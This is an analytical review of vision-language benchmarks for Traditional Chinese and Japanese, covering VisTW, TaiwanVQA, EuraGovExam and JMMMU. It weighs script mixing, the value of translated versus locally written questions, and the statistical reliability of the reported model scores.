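VisTW's developers concluded in 2025 that models trained specifically for Traditional Chinese still do significantly worse than their Simplified Chinese counterparts on Traditional Chinese images. They based the comparison on Breeze2, a pair of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters that the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek built on Meta's Llama. On the exam questions, Breeze2-8B scored 29.2%, against 34.5% for InternVL2.5-8B, a model of the same size from the mainland group OpenGVLab.

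With 3,795 questions, the difference between two such scores varies by chance by only about one percentage point, so a gap of five points is real, but its size is harder to judge. After an adjustment for guessing, Breeze2-8B could answer about 6% of the questions and InternVL2.5-8B about 13%. GPT-4o mini did better than Breeze2-8B without seeing any of the pictures.

Other models of modest size make the pattern less tidy.

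| Model | Developer | Exam, step by step | Exam, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Alibaba | 35.9% | 34.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | OpenGVLab | 34.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Meta | 32.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Alibaba | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Breeze2-3B | MediaTek | 29.7% | 26.7% |
| Breeze2-8B | MediaTek | 29.2% | 29.9% |
| CogVLM2 19B | THUDM | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | DeepSeek | 27.8% | 25.9% |

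Two of the mainland Chinese models did worse than Breeze2-8B, and a third scored less than a point higher with reasoning and lower without it. Meta's Llama, which has no particular focus on Chinese, beat both Breeze models. In the table, Breeze2 trailed the better small models of its time, whatever script they had mostly learned from.

Several things could explain the five-point gap. Alibaba and OpenGVLab may have had more data, more computing power or better methods for training models on images. Breeze2 may also have lost points for reasons unrelated to either script, such as how well it followed the required answer format. Huang and colleagues found that a single placeholder character in the example answer moved one very large model from last place (58.2%) to first (83.9%) on the same questions, because the model had copied the example. VisTW's prompts also use a placeholder, and the five-point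 gap is much smaller than that 26-point change.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of script, because different models answered the same Traditional Chinese questions and no question appeared in both scripts. A controlled test would have the same model answer each question, with the same figure, in both Simplified and Traditional characters. Isolating the effect of specialised training would require comparing one base model trained with and without extra Traditional Chinese material.

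The result slightly favours translated and converted tests, if it bears on the dispute at all. Those tests measure general skill with images, which seems to have mattered more on this Taiwanese exam than a deliberate focus on Taiwan. But a comparison of two models from one company can't settle the question.

### Right answers in the wrong characters

The 2026 version deals with a failure that the earlier scores could not show. Suppose a model works through the accounting question correctly but writes its reasoning in Simplified characters, with 预期信用损失 for "expected credit loss" where a reader in Taiwan expects 預期信用損失. It ends with the line 答案: D ("answer: D"), which is the same in both scripts. The scoring program checks only the letter D against the key and marks the question as correct, so the model gets the same mark as one that wrote flawless Traditional Chinese.

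The 2025 exam prompts asked for answers "in Chinese" without specifying Traditional characters, so a reply in Simplified followed the instructions. The judge for the photographs had no rule about characters either. It deducted points for factual errors, omissions, poor organisation and unsuitable additions, so an accurate, well-organised reply in Simplified could have earned 10 points.

For the 2026 version, Tam and colleagues prompted models in Taiwanese Mandarin and measured character mixing in the replies, which ranged from 3% to 19%. What that range means for a user depends on whether it is a share of characters or a share of answers. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025), a text-only study of a small Traditional Chinese model, defines a measure of each kind. One is the share of characters in an answer that break a Traditional-only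 rule. The other is whether an answer has no such characters, which gives a share of answers when averaged.

If each of a hundred answers is a hundred characters long and contains three Simplified characters, 3% of the characters are wrong and no answer is clean. If instead three answers are entirely in Simplified and the rest have no errors, 97% of the answers are clean, and fewer than 3% of the characters are wrong because the two scripts share many characters. For the same reason, a model with 19% wrong characters would be writing a large part of its text in Simplified. A model that mixes scripts in 19% of its answers would still give a clean reply about four times out of five.

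Either way, photographs from Taiwan are not needed to find character mixing. A converted mainland question would also reveal it if the model answered in its own words and someone checked the characters. So this result is strong evidence against relying on multiple-choice scores, but much weaker evidence against script conversion.

Any fixed rule for how much to deduct for mixing in Simplified characters would be arbitrary. Tam and colleagues based their deduction, which they call a purity penalty, on perceptual thresholds, the points at which the users they tested started to notice the mixing. A reader may miss one stray Simplified character in a long answer, but a whole paragraph of them will look as though it came from somewhere else. Tying the penalty to what users notice keeps a model from losing much over slips that hardly anyone sees. It also makes the penalty specific to the people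 tested, and readers in Hong Kong, or teachers marking homework, might be less tolerant.

With the penalty applied, Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat Qwen3 235B, the strongest model with downloadable weights, by up to 22 percentage points on the photograph questions. That is far more than chance would normally produce over 141 questions. Newer models have since replaced both models, but the gap is still worth examining because it combines the quality of the answers with the characters used to write them.

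A hypothetical penalty shows how much character mixing can affect scores. It ignores mixing of up to 2%, then takes off one point out of ten for each further five percentage points. Two models whose answers both earn 7 points, but which mix characters 3% and 19% of the time, would end up with 6.8 and 3.6. The whole gap of 32 percentage points would come from the mixing. With a much milder penalty, a gap of 22 percentage points would have to come almost entirely from the answers. Only the scores before the penalty can show how much worse Qwen3 was at understanding Taiwanese photographs. The choice of judge also matters, because the two judges of 2025 disagreed most about a pair made up of a Gemini model and a Qwen model.

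A penalty for Simplified characters also misses some regional errors. A program that looks only for characters that never occur in Traditional text will miss 以后 ("after"), which should be 以後, because 后 exists in both scripts. It will miss vocabulary errors written in Traditional characters too, such as 地鐵 for the Taipei metro.

Huang and colleagues screen their own questions for Simplified-only characters and for mainland words written in Traditional characters, such as 網絡 ("network") and 軟件 ("software"), for which Taiwan uses 網路 and 軟體. Their strict list includes a word only if it appears in neither 4.4 million characters of Taiwanese prose nor some 255,000 exam questions. Checking a model's answers against such a list would flag mainland words that a count of Simplified characters misses.

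## TaiwanVQA and EuraGovExam: reading Taiwanese text and knowing what it refers to

A score on VisTW's exam questions combines reading, subject knowledge and reasoning, so it can't show whether a model has trouble with Traditional characters themselves. Two other tests give better evidence. *TaiwanVQA* (Hsieh, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions about Taiwanese photographs by whether a model has to read the writing in the picture. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) gives models scans of civil-service exam questions from Taiwan and four other places, so a model has to read everything, including the answer options, from the image.

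### Two questions about each photograph

For TaiwanVQA, nine contributors photographed things particular to Taiwan, mostly signs and food, and wrote two four-option questions about each picture. To answer a recognition question, the model must identify something in the photograph. A reasoning question also requires other information, such as what the thing is for, where it is or what it costs. The test has 1,000 photographs and 2,000 questions, and another 1,736 photographs are for training.

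One training photograph shows a 1931 diploma. The recognition question asks which degree it is for (Bachelor of Agriculture), and the reasoning question asks which present-day school awarded it. The diploma names 臺北帝國大學, Taipei Imperial University, and a model can read those characters without knowing that the university is now National Taiwan University.

Contributors labelled 344 of the recognition questions as OCR items, which require reading Traditional Chinese in the picture, and 656 as answerable without reading. They classed 246 reasoning questions as "basic" (the answer follows from the image), 674 as needing outside knowledge of Taiwan, and 80 as visually complex, with several objects whose positions matter. Four people checked a sample of 100 recognition questions and agreed with the OCR label 96% of the time on average.

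The scoring is stricter than usual. Each question appears four times, with the options shifted by one place each time, and a model gets credit only if it is right all four times. For a photograph of oyster vermicelli, a Taiwanese noodle dish, the correct letter is D, then C, then B, then A. A model that always answers B gets no credit, and one that picks a random letter each time gets credit for about one question in 256. But a model that guesses a dish and chooses it all four times will be right on about a quarter of the questions. The chance level can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 25%, so the usual correction for guessing doesn't apply.

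### Reading printed characters is the easier part

Hsieh and colleagues tested twelve models. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, in per cent.

| Model | Recognition, reading needed | Recognition, no reading | Basic reasoning | Outside knowledge | Visually complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.6 | 85.1 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 56.1 |
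| InternVL3 78B | 93.6 | 82.8 | 74.3 | 62.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 94.8 | 79.3 | 67.8 | 60.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.5 | 66.0 | 51.8 | 44.7 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.0 | 63.6 | 45.3 | 40.3 | 25.6 |

TaiwanVQA has no Simplified version, so it can't directly measure how much accuracy a model loses on Traditional script. But models' error rates on it limit how large that loss could be. Qwen2.5-VL 72B missed 5.2% of the questions that require reading, so even if it read Simplified signs perfectly, Traditional script would lower its accuracy on questions like these by at most 5.2 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the limit is 2.9 points.

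This holds only for models that have learned to read Chinese well. Llama 3.2 90B did slightly worse on questions that require reading than on those that don't, and Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-Vision also did worse on them, scoring 30.8% against 37.5%. The mainland Qwen and InternVL models read Taiwanese signs much better than Llama, so having developers who mostly work with Simplified text apparently doesn't hurt them much.

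Reading questions may also be easy because the answer is printed in the picture. A model can match a sign's characters to one of the four options without knowing what the sign means. The contributors' guidelines may have made this easier by ruling out visible text and objects as options. This rule presumably applies only to wrong options, so the right answer will often be the only option that appears in the photograph. Matching still requires telling Traditional characters apart, so the high scores are good evidence that the models can recognize the script, but weaker evidence that they understood what they read.

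For the same reason, the gap between 94.8% and 79.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B doesn't only reflect the difference between reading text and knowing what it refers to. The two groups of questions also cover different subjects. Animals and plants were the hardest recognition topic for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 82.1%, and naming a tree from a photograph is a different skill from understanding a culture.

On TaiwanVQA, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was only two points behind GPT-4o at reading Taiwanese text, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions that need outside knowledge, it was 24 points behind. A test that measured only the reading of Traditional characters would make these models look alike. This supports the critics of script conversion, which adds no Taiwanese knowledge to a test. But a converted exam would probably still rank GPT-4o higher, as almost any exam would,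 and TaiwanVQA can't show whether it would get the size of the gap right.

The multiple-choice results only partly support Hsieh and colleagues' claim that cultural reasoning is the key bottleneck. The basic reasoning questions need no outside knowledge, yet Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 27 points lower on them than on the reading questions. It scored another seven points lower on questions that need knowledge of Taiwan, while GPT-4o's score did not drop. Nearly all models did worst on the visually complex questions. Much of the gap between recognition and reasoning therefore comes from drawing conclusions about a picture, which would be difficult whatever country the picture came from.

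### Withholding the picture or the options

Hsieh and colleagues also tested five models without the photographs. Overall accuracy fell from 51.5–89.4% to 11.2–27.7%, so most questions need the picture. Four of the five models still scored between 27.6% and 30.8% on the reasoning questions, slightly above what a perfectly consistent guesser would get, so the wording probably gives away a few answers. None reached 25% on the recognition questions. Contributors were told to include misleading options, which may have drawn the models to plausible wrong answers.

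A second experiment kept the pictures but removed the answer options, so the models answered in their own words. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Overall scores fell by 9 to 23 points for most models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 89.4% to 71.9%. The losses varied widely by question type. Each cell in the table gives the score with options, then the score without them.

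| Model | Reading needed | Basic reasoning | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 → 89.5 | 89.4 → 74.3 | 84.7 → 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.6 → 86.0 | 68.6 → 67.3 | 68.5 → 53.6 |
| InternVL3 78B | 93.6 → 81.4 | 74.3 → 61.2 | 62.6 → 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 94.8 → 84.0 | 67.8 → 66.1 | 60.9 → 39.2 |

Without answer options, all four models lost the most on questions that need outside knowledge, between 15 and 30 points. This is the best evidence in TaiwanVQA that the models' gap in local knowledge is larger than their gap in reading. The options had helped because picking a festival's name from a list is easier than recalling it. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL 72B lost less than two points on the basic questions, so a strict judge can't explain the whole decline.

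Some of the decline may still come from the method. The contributors wrote the questions to go with options, and the sample prompt still asks "which of the following" snacks is in the picture, even though the list has been removed. A model that answers "noodles" might have picked "oyster vermicelli" from a list. The prompt also banned words such as "uncertain" and "maybe", so models had to guess when they couldn't identify the answer. But a model had to be right only once instead of four times, which should have raised scores. Hsieh and colleagues say the results need further checking.

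Removing the answer options also changed the ranking of the models. With options, InternVL3 78B scored 75.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 72.8%. Without them, InternVL3 78B scored 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.8%. A Taiwanese developer choosing between the two by score would pick a different model depending on the format, even with the same photographs and questions, so a local test is not enough to settle the choice.

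A model that can read the text in a Taiwanese photograph and knows the relevant facts may still answer wrongly because it fails to connect those facts to the picture. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how models handle cultural concepts named in text with how they handle them in pictures. Several models scored above 70% at describing the named concepts, and their accuracy at recognising a concept in an image was up to 26.5 points higher for concepts they knew. But models, including larger ones, often failed to use what they knew when the question came with a picture. A model might know the history of National Taiwan University and still fail to connect it to the diploma. To detect this, a test would have to ask for each fact twice, once with the photograph and once with the name written out. TaiwanVQA's text-only baseline doesn't do this, because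 it removes the picture without supplying the name of what it showed.

### Training on Taiwanese photographs

If missing local knowledge is the problem, more local training data should help. Hsieh and colleagues trained two small models on the 1,736 photographs they had kept out of the test. They trained one version of each model on 3,472 human-written questions, and another on those questions plus 5,208 dialogues about the same photographs. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues from captions generated by an Alibaba model.

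Llama 3.2 11B's score on recognition questions rose from 45.6% to 51.6% with the human-written questions and to 61.0% with the dialogues added. Its reasoning score rose from 19.1% to 27.0% and then to 36.4%. Phi-3.5-Vision gained at most three points on either type of question.

It is hard to say how much of Llama's gain comes from knowledge of Taiwan. Llama also improved on MMMU, an English exam benchmark, from 37.7% to 43.7% with the human-written questions alone. Photographs of Taiwanese street life don't teach university subjects, so some of the training must have taught general skills, such as answering with a single letter. The strict scoring rule also rewards consistency. Before training, Llama's reasoning score was below the 25% that a perfectly consistent guesser would get, so steadier answers alone could have raised it. The experiment had no comparison group trained on the same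 number of photographs from elsewhere, which would have separated these effects. Even after training, Llama did worse than Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which scored 74.1% on recognition and 45.4% on reasoning with no extra training.

### Whole exam questions as images

In TaiwanVQA, the model receives the question as text and has to read only the sign or menu in the photograph. EuraGovExam requires much more reading because the question itself is in the image. Kim and colleagues collected more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from official exam papers in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union. The EU questions are official samples, since the EU generally doesn't publish its real exams. Annotators cut each question out of the scanned page by hand and kept its original language, typeface and layout. The model's only text input is an instruction to solve the question in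 the image and finish with "The answer is", followed by a letter.

Kim and colleagues tested 28 models. The table shows the accuracy of four of them and the average of all 28, in per cent.

| Model | Taiwan | South Korea | EU | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | 94.8 | 91.2 | 83.9 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1 | 74.4 | 89.0 | 31.3 | 66.5 |
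| GPT-5.2 | 78.7 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 73.8 | 53.5 |
| Average of 28 models | 57 | 42 | 52 | 35 | 38 |

These averages don't show which languages models handle best, because the exams differ in difficulty and subject mix. A model that reads Chinese and Japanese equally well would still score higher on Taiwan's exam if the questions there were easier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that firm conclusions about the effect of script would need controlled experiments. Ranking languages would require the same questions in each language, as in a translated test, or scores from human candidates to show how hard each exam is.

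High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A low score on the Indian questions could come from the script, the layout, the mathematics or the subject. But a model can't get 95% on Taiwanese exam pages without reading them, however easy the questions are, because it would score near chance on pages it couldn't read. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 all scored above 93% on the Taiwanese part, so dense printed Traditional Chinese is no serious obstacle for the strongest models tested. This part has only about 560 questions, judging by the reported percentages, but that is enough for this conclusion.

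GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored 16 points lower on Taiwan's questions. The drop more likely reflects settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, than a lost ability to read Chinese.

### Japan's low scores and the variance ratio

Gemini 3 Pro's results for Taiwan and Japan are the most striking in EuraGovExam. Another table in the paper gives 97.5% and 29.6%, a minor difference. Kim and colleagues attribute the Japanese scores to vertical writing, the mix of Chinese characters with Japan's own syllabic scripts, and the small pronunciation guides next to some characters. They point out that Taiwan and Japan both use Chinese characters, so something beyond the characters must matter.

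However, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 87.6% on the same Japanese questions, so the exam is neither unreadable nor extremely hard. Something went wrong with Gemini 3 Pro in particular, and the problem may not have been reading. EuraGovExam counts an answer as wrong if it is missing or in the wrong format, and it limits the length of each reply, so a model that runs out of space while working through a problem gets no credit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 7.1% on the Japanese questions, far below random guessing, which is hard to explain unless many of its answers were missing or invalid. The same may have happened to Gemini 3 Pro. The share of invalid answers for each region would show whether it did.

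Kim and colleagues' main statistical result is that models' scores vary more by region than by subject. For each of 28 models, they calculated the variance of its five regional scores and the variance of its 17 subject scores. The average variance was 160.53 across regions and 64.20 across subjects, a ratio of 2.50. These averages correspond to standard deviations of about 13 and 8 points.

The ratio depends heavily on which exams are in the set. The published scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro have a variance of about 81 across the five regions and 30 across the subjects. Without India, the variance across the other four regions is about 10, although the subject scores still include the Indian questions. For this model, most of the regional effect is the difficulty of India's exam. The regions also differ in language, script, page layout, exam difficulty and subject mix all at once. A further analysis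 by Kim and colleagues partly allows for subject mix, but no analysis of these scores can separate script from difficulty, because each exam exists in only one version.

EuraGovExam also concludes that tests which ignore script and layout will underestimate the differences users encounter. This is plausible and agrees with the critics of translated tests, but the paper's data don't demonstrate it for Taiwan, where models had the least trouble with the scans. Of the 50 questions that all 28 models got wrong, 30 came from India and none from Taiwan.

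### Vertical text, menus and handwriting

Exam papers and most shop signs are in clean print. TaiwanVQA's recognition questions about trademarks and shop signs were among the easiest, with scores between 94.2% and 99.2% for GPT-4o, InternVL3 78B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same four models scored between 68.8% and 87.5% on recognition questions about menus, and GPT-4o answered 29.6% of the menu questions that need reasoning correctly. The percentages imply only 16 recognition questions and 27 reasoning questions about menus, so the exact figures mean little. Lower scores on menus would still not be surprising, because menus fit many dishes and prices into small type and, in Taiwan, are often handwritten.

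*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text* (Sasagawa, Kurita and Kawahara, 2025) tested models on images of generated Japanese passages, some written horizontally and some vertically. It measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed to repair a transcription, divided by the length of the correct text. GPT-4.1's error rate was 1% to 2% on horizontal text and 18% to 56% on vertical text, depending on the number of columns. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did about as badly. Qwen2.5-VL 7B sometimes read across the columns as if the lines were horizontal, which produces nonsense even if it recognises every character.

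Training on about 18,000 artificial images cut Qwen2.5-VL 7B's error rate on vertical text in such images from around 100% to below 0.3%. On 100 real pages, mostly from Japanese public bodies, its error rate fell only from 88.5% to 40.5%, and two other models didn't improve noticeably. Models can therefore learn reading direction quickly, but real documents have further difficulties. This gives some support to Kim and colleagues' explanation of the Japanese scores, to the extent that the exam questions are set vertically. It doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro did so much worse than its predecessor.

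Older and more formal Traditional Chinese texts also run vertically, and there is little evidence on these. Yu, Wu and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Chinese Ancient Documents* that existing document benchmarks concentrate on English print and Simplified Chinese. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* (2026), from the university library at HKUST in Hong Kong, describes a small trial with five newspaper clippings from 1945. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, recognised characters well but often read the columns in the wrong order, and it replaced Traditional characters with Simplified ones. GPT-5 lost its place in one article and produced a ten-point list of policies that the article didn't contain.

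Gemini 3 followed the columns correctly but turned a phrase about staging plays on the atrocities of "Japanese bandits" into one about everyday plays. HKUST Library attributes this to safety training, which supposedly made the model soften the text. A simpler explanation is that the model misread 寇 (bandit) as 常 (usual), which looks similar in old newsprint, but five clippings are too few to tell which explanation is right. The trial shows a kind of error that TaiwanVQA's multiple-choice questions can miss, since a model that invents text can still pick the right option.

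The evidence on handwriting is indirect. Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, tested thirteen systems on handwritten English, Chinese and mathematical formulas, and concluded that they were far from faithful transcription. Some models corrected the writer's mistakes, so the output read well but didn't match the page. The Chinese part consists of 12,529 images from a mainland data set and students' compositions, with no separate Traditional section. Guo and colleagues also discarded public samples that Qwen2.5-VL 72B read easily, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary handwriting. The results don't show how well a model would read a handwritten menu in Tainan, but 97%, the score on printed signs, is certainly too optimistic a guess.

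Models can also work out a character they don't recognise from the rest of the sentence. The Open Culture Foundation's *AI Research Internship 2026* (2026), from Taiwan, includes a test of 154 Cantonese characters that are rare in standard Chinese. Its 4,930 images show the characters in words, in whole sentences and on their own, where a model has to recognise the shape. Two models with about 4 billion parameters failed on characters from the extended parts of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A good score on Taiwanese signs evidently does not guarantee that a small model can read written Cantonese.

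Models have much more trouble reading many other scripts. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues tested models on images of text in more than 100 scripts. Most models worked well on fewer than ten, and even the best on fewer than thirty. Traditional Chinese is among the well-supported scripts, at least in print. If models can barely read a community's script, questions about local knowledge would mostly measure reading, and the contrast that TaiwanVQA found could not appear.

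## JMMMU: translated and newly written Japanese questions in one test

VisTW and TaiwanVQA contain only questions from Taiwan. Finding out what a translated test would have missed requires giving the same models both translated and locally written questions, as the Japanese benchmark *JMMMU* does (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,320 questions cover 28 subjects. Of these, 720 are culture-agnostic questions translated from MMMU, the English exam benchmark, in subjects such as chemistry and electronics, where the content is the same everywhere. The other 600 are culture-specific questions, written from scratch, that require knowledge particular to a community. Some text-only tests in Nordic and Baltic languages sort their questions with similar labels.

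### Making the two parts

MMMU's validation set has 900 questions, 30 in each of 30 subjects. Onohara and colleagues dropped six subjects (art, art theory, geography, history, literature and sociology) because they judged that the questions would be especially unfamiliar to people in Japan, and kept the other 24. The label "culture-agnostic" therefore applies to whole subjects, and an individual accounting question may still depend on American practice.

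GPT-4o drafted the Japanese translations, and nineteen university students, including the paper's authors, revised them. All were native speakers who knew the subjects. They rewrote unnatural phrasing and checked that technical terms matched Japanese usage.

Half of the translated questions also had English in the picture, which the students painted over with Japanese in an image editor. One picture is a table of unit costs, with direct materials at ¥1,000 and direct labour at ¥900. The students converted dollars at a flat rate of ¥100, which kept every ratio the same. The materials presumably cost $10 in the original. A market rate would have produced amounts like ¥1,487 and made the sums harder in Japanese than in English.

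POLYCHARTQA avoids the painting by redrawing charts from translated data. Sugiura, Sasagawa and colleagues (2026) used this method on English charts for *Jagle*, a set of Japanese training data, and found no rendering failures or unnatural Japanese when they inspected the results by hand.

The 600 new questions are split evenly between Japanese art, Japanese heritage, Japanese history, and world history as covered in Japanese textbooks. Most of the pictures come from Wikimedia Commons. A typical question shows a castle and asks whether it is Nagoya, Hirosaki, Hikone or Matsumoto. The writers kept the text short and avoided options that stand out, to make the answer hard to guess without the picture. This mostly worked, as GPT-4o without pictures scored 35.5% on the new questions, about ten points above chance, and 40.3% on the translated ones.

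### The same questions in English and Japanese

The 720 translated questions also exist in English, so a difference between a model's scores on the two versions can't come from subject matter. All 19 models that Onohara and colleagues tested scored lower in Japanese, by 4.3 points on average and 8.6 at most.

Onohara and colleagues attribute this gap purely to language, which is slightly too strong. GPT-4o scored almost the same in English (52.1%) and Japanese (51.8%), but it answered 28.6% of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages. In about 70% of the cases where only the Japanese answer was right, it worked through the problem before answering in Japanese but not in English, even though the prompt asked only for a letter. So part of its Japanese score comes from extra reasoning, and the drop caused by language itself may be larger than 0.3 points.

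JMMMU also tests the effect of translating the pictures. It compares three versions of the 360 questions with English in the picture, with everything in English, only the question in Japanese, or both in Japanese. Averaged over the 18 models with published figures, the scores are 37.2%, 35.4% and 34.5%. Translating the picture as well as the question lowered the average by less than a point and changed no model's score by more than 3.1 points. With 360 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

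The models' scores also moved in opposite directions when only the question was in Japanese. GPT-4o gained 7.2 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 8.4. Onohara and colleagues conclude that translating only the text could bias an evaluation. The evidence for that is weak for these questions, perhaps because many of the pictures are tables, where the numbers matter more than the labels. The words would matter more in a picture of a street sign.

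### Two models that were level until the questions changed

Only the comparison between translated and new questions bears on the dispute. The results are from 2024 and are in per cent, and chance is about 25% in every column.

| Model | English originals | Translated | Newly written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1 | 51.8 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.1 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.1 | 44.2 | 60.3 |
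| Pangea 7B | 35.9 | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| EvoVLM JP v2 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 45.2 |
| Mantis 8B | 36.0 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA CALM2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 41.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 29.9 | 29.0 | 33.7 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied on the English questions and scored within 1.2 points of each other on the Japanese translations. On the newly written Japanese questions, GPT-4o scored 15.7 points higher. The translated questions alone would have made the two models look about equally good in Japanese.

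The 1.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. If we treat the questions as a sample from all those the team might have used, a score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.9 points for each model on the translated part. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.6 points here. The gap is less than half of that.

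On the 600 new questions, the two standard errors are 1.9 and 2.0 points, and the standard error of the difference is 2.8. The 15.7-point gap is more than five times as large. The change in this gap between the translated and new questions is what matters for translated tests. The gap is 14.5 points larger on the new questions, with a standard error of 3.8, which is still far too large a change to be due to chance.

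This calculation treats the two models' answers as independent, but both models answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller. That makes the large gap more secure, but the small gap of 1.2 points, or about nine questions out of 720, still can't be distinguished from chance. For nine questions to be two standard errors, the models' results would have to differ on no more than about 20 questions, and GPT-4o's own results differed on more than a quarter of the 720 when the language changed.

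### What the spread does and doesn't mean

Most models did better on the culture-specific part than on the translated part, including GPT-4o, which scored 15 points higher. But the two parts differ in difficulty. The translated subjects include engineering and accounting, where a model has to calculate, while many of the new questions ask it to recognise something and recall a fact. Comparing one model's two scores therefore can't show whether it does well or badly on Japanese culture. The evidence against translated tests is that models with similar scores on one part score differently on the other.

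A more serious objection is that the new questions are about art and history as well as Japan, and the translated part has almost no art or history questions. GPT-4o may have been better at the humanities in any language, and JMMMU has no English art and history questions that would test this.

A general advantage in the humanities would probably explain only a small part of the 15.7 points. Onohara and colleagues cite a difference of 0.8 points between the two models on the whole of MMMU, including the six dropped subjects, which make up a fifth of the questions. If the models were level on the other four fifths, they would differ by about 4 points on the dropped subjects. This is a rough estimate, because the 0.8 points come from Anthropic's own tests, which used different settings.

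A model can know some areas of Japanese culture better than others, and GPT-4o's lead varied by subject. It was 24 points on Japanese heritage, 21 on Japanese art, 13 on world history and 4 on Japanese history. With 150 questions per subject, the standard error of each gap is between five and six points, so the two models may have been equally good at Japanese history.

Onohara and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors on the new questions by hand. In 53.8% it read the picture correctly but lacked the knowledge to answer, as when it recognised Shuri Castle but could not supply the related fact. In 30.8% it misread the picture, for example taking Sado Island for Ishigaki Island. In 10.6% it declined to answer, typically when it had to identify a historical figure such as the bacteriologist Hideyo Noguchi. These refusals reflect OpenAI's privacy rules more than the model's knowledge. Onohara and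 colleagues did not sort Claude's errors, so refusals may also explain part of the gap between its score and GPT-4o's. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because GPT-4o's lead was largest on art and heritage, where questions about people's faces should be rarer.

### Models trained on Japanese data

Two of the 2024 models, Sakana AI's EvoVLM JP v2 and CyberAgent's LLaVA CALM2, came from Japanese companies that trained them on both Japanese and English data. Their scores fell little from English to Japanese, by 1.7 and 0.5 points. Onohara and colleagues take this as a sign that Japanese data closes the language gap. But LLaVA CALM2 scored only five points above chance in English, so its score had little room to fall. LLaVA-1.6 13B, which does not officially support Japanese, had the same English score and fell 0.9 points.

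The results on the new questions are better evidence. LLaVA CALM2 and LLaVA-1.6 13B tied on the translated questions, but CALM2 scored 7.8 points higher on the new ones. EvoVLM JP v2 and Mantis 8B also tied on the translated questions, and EvoVLM scored 5.7 points higher on the new ones. These gaps are roughly three and two standard errors, respectively. Pangea, trained on 39 languages including Japanese, scored highest among open models on the new questions.

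Still, these models differ in more than their training data. In *Jagle*, Sugiura and colleagues controlled for this by training the same small 2.2-billion-parameter model on three sets of data: FineVision, an English collection; Jagle, a Japanese one with 9.2 million examples; and the two together. They then averaged its scores on ten Japanese tests, including JMMMU, and ten English ones.

| Training data | Ten Japanese tests | Ten English tests |
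|---|---|---|
| English only | 29.6 | 57.7 |
| Japanese only | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 50.1 | 59.6 |

The model trained only on English data beats the one trained only on Japanese data by five points on the English tests but trails it by 22 points on the Japanese tests. The ten Japanese tests include many documents, slides and charts, so much of the gain must come from reading Japanese, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from knowledge of Japan. Only about 155,000 of Jagle's examples are translations, and nearly all the rest come from Japanese sources such as Wikipedia, web pages and government PDFs.

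### Does the spread persist in newer models?

*JMMMU-Pro* (Miyai, Onohara and colleagues, December 2025) tested 14 models on a corrected JMMMU and on a harder version of it. The corrections make the scores hard to compare with those of 2024. The team turned 50 open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones, fixed two faulty items and began counting replies the program couldn't parse as wrong instead of assigning them a random answer.

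JMMMU-Pro has the same 1,320 questions, but each is a single image containing the picture, question and options. A model therefore has to read the question from the image, as in EuraGovExam. Miyai and colleagues used Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, to lay the questions out as exam sheets, blackboards, web pages and television quiz shows. They accepted 71% of the images at the first review, regenerated most of the others, and made 67 by hand, mainly those with long or very small text.

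The table gives the scores of seven models, in per cent. The scores for Qwen2.5-VL 32B come from a conference version of the paper, Miyai, Onohara and colleagues' *JMMMU-Pro* (2026).

| Model | JMMMU, translated | JMMMU, new | JMMMU-Pro, translated | JMMMU-Pro, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.4 | 95.0 | 80.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 79.2 | 88.3 |
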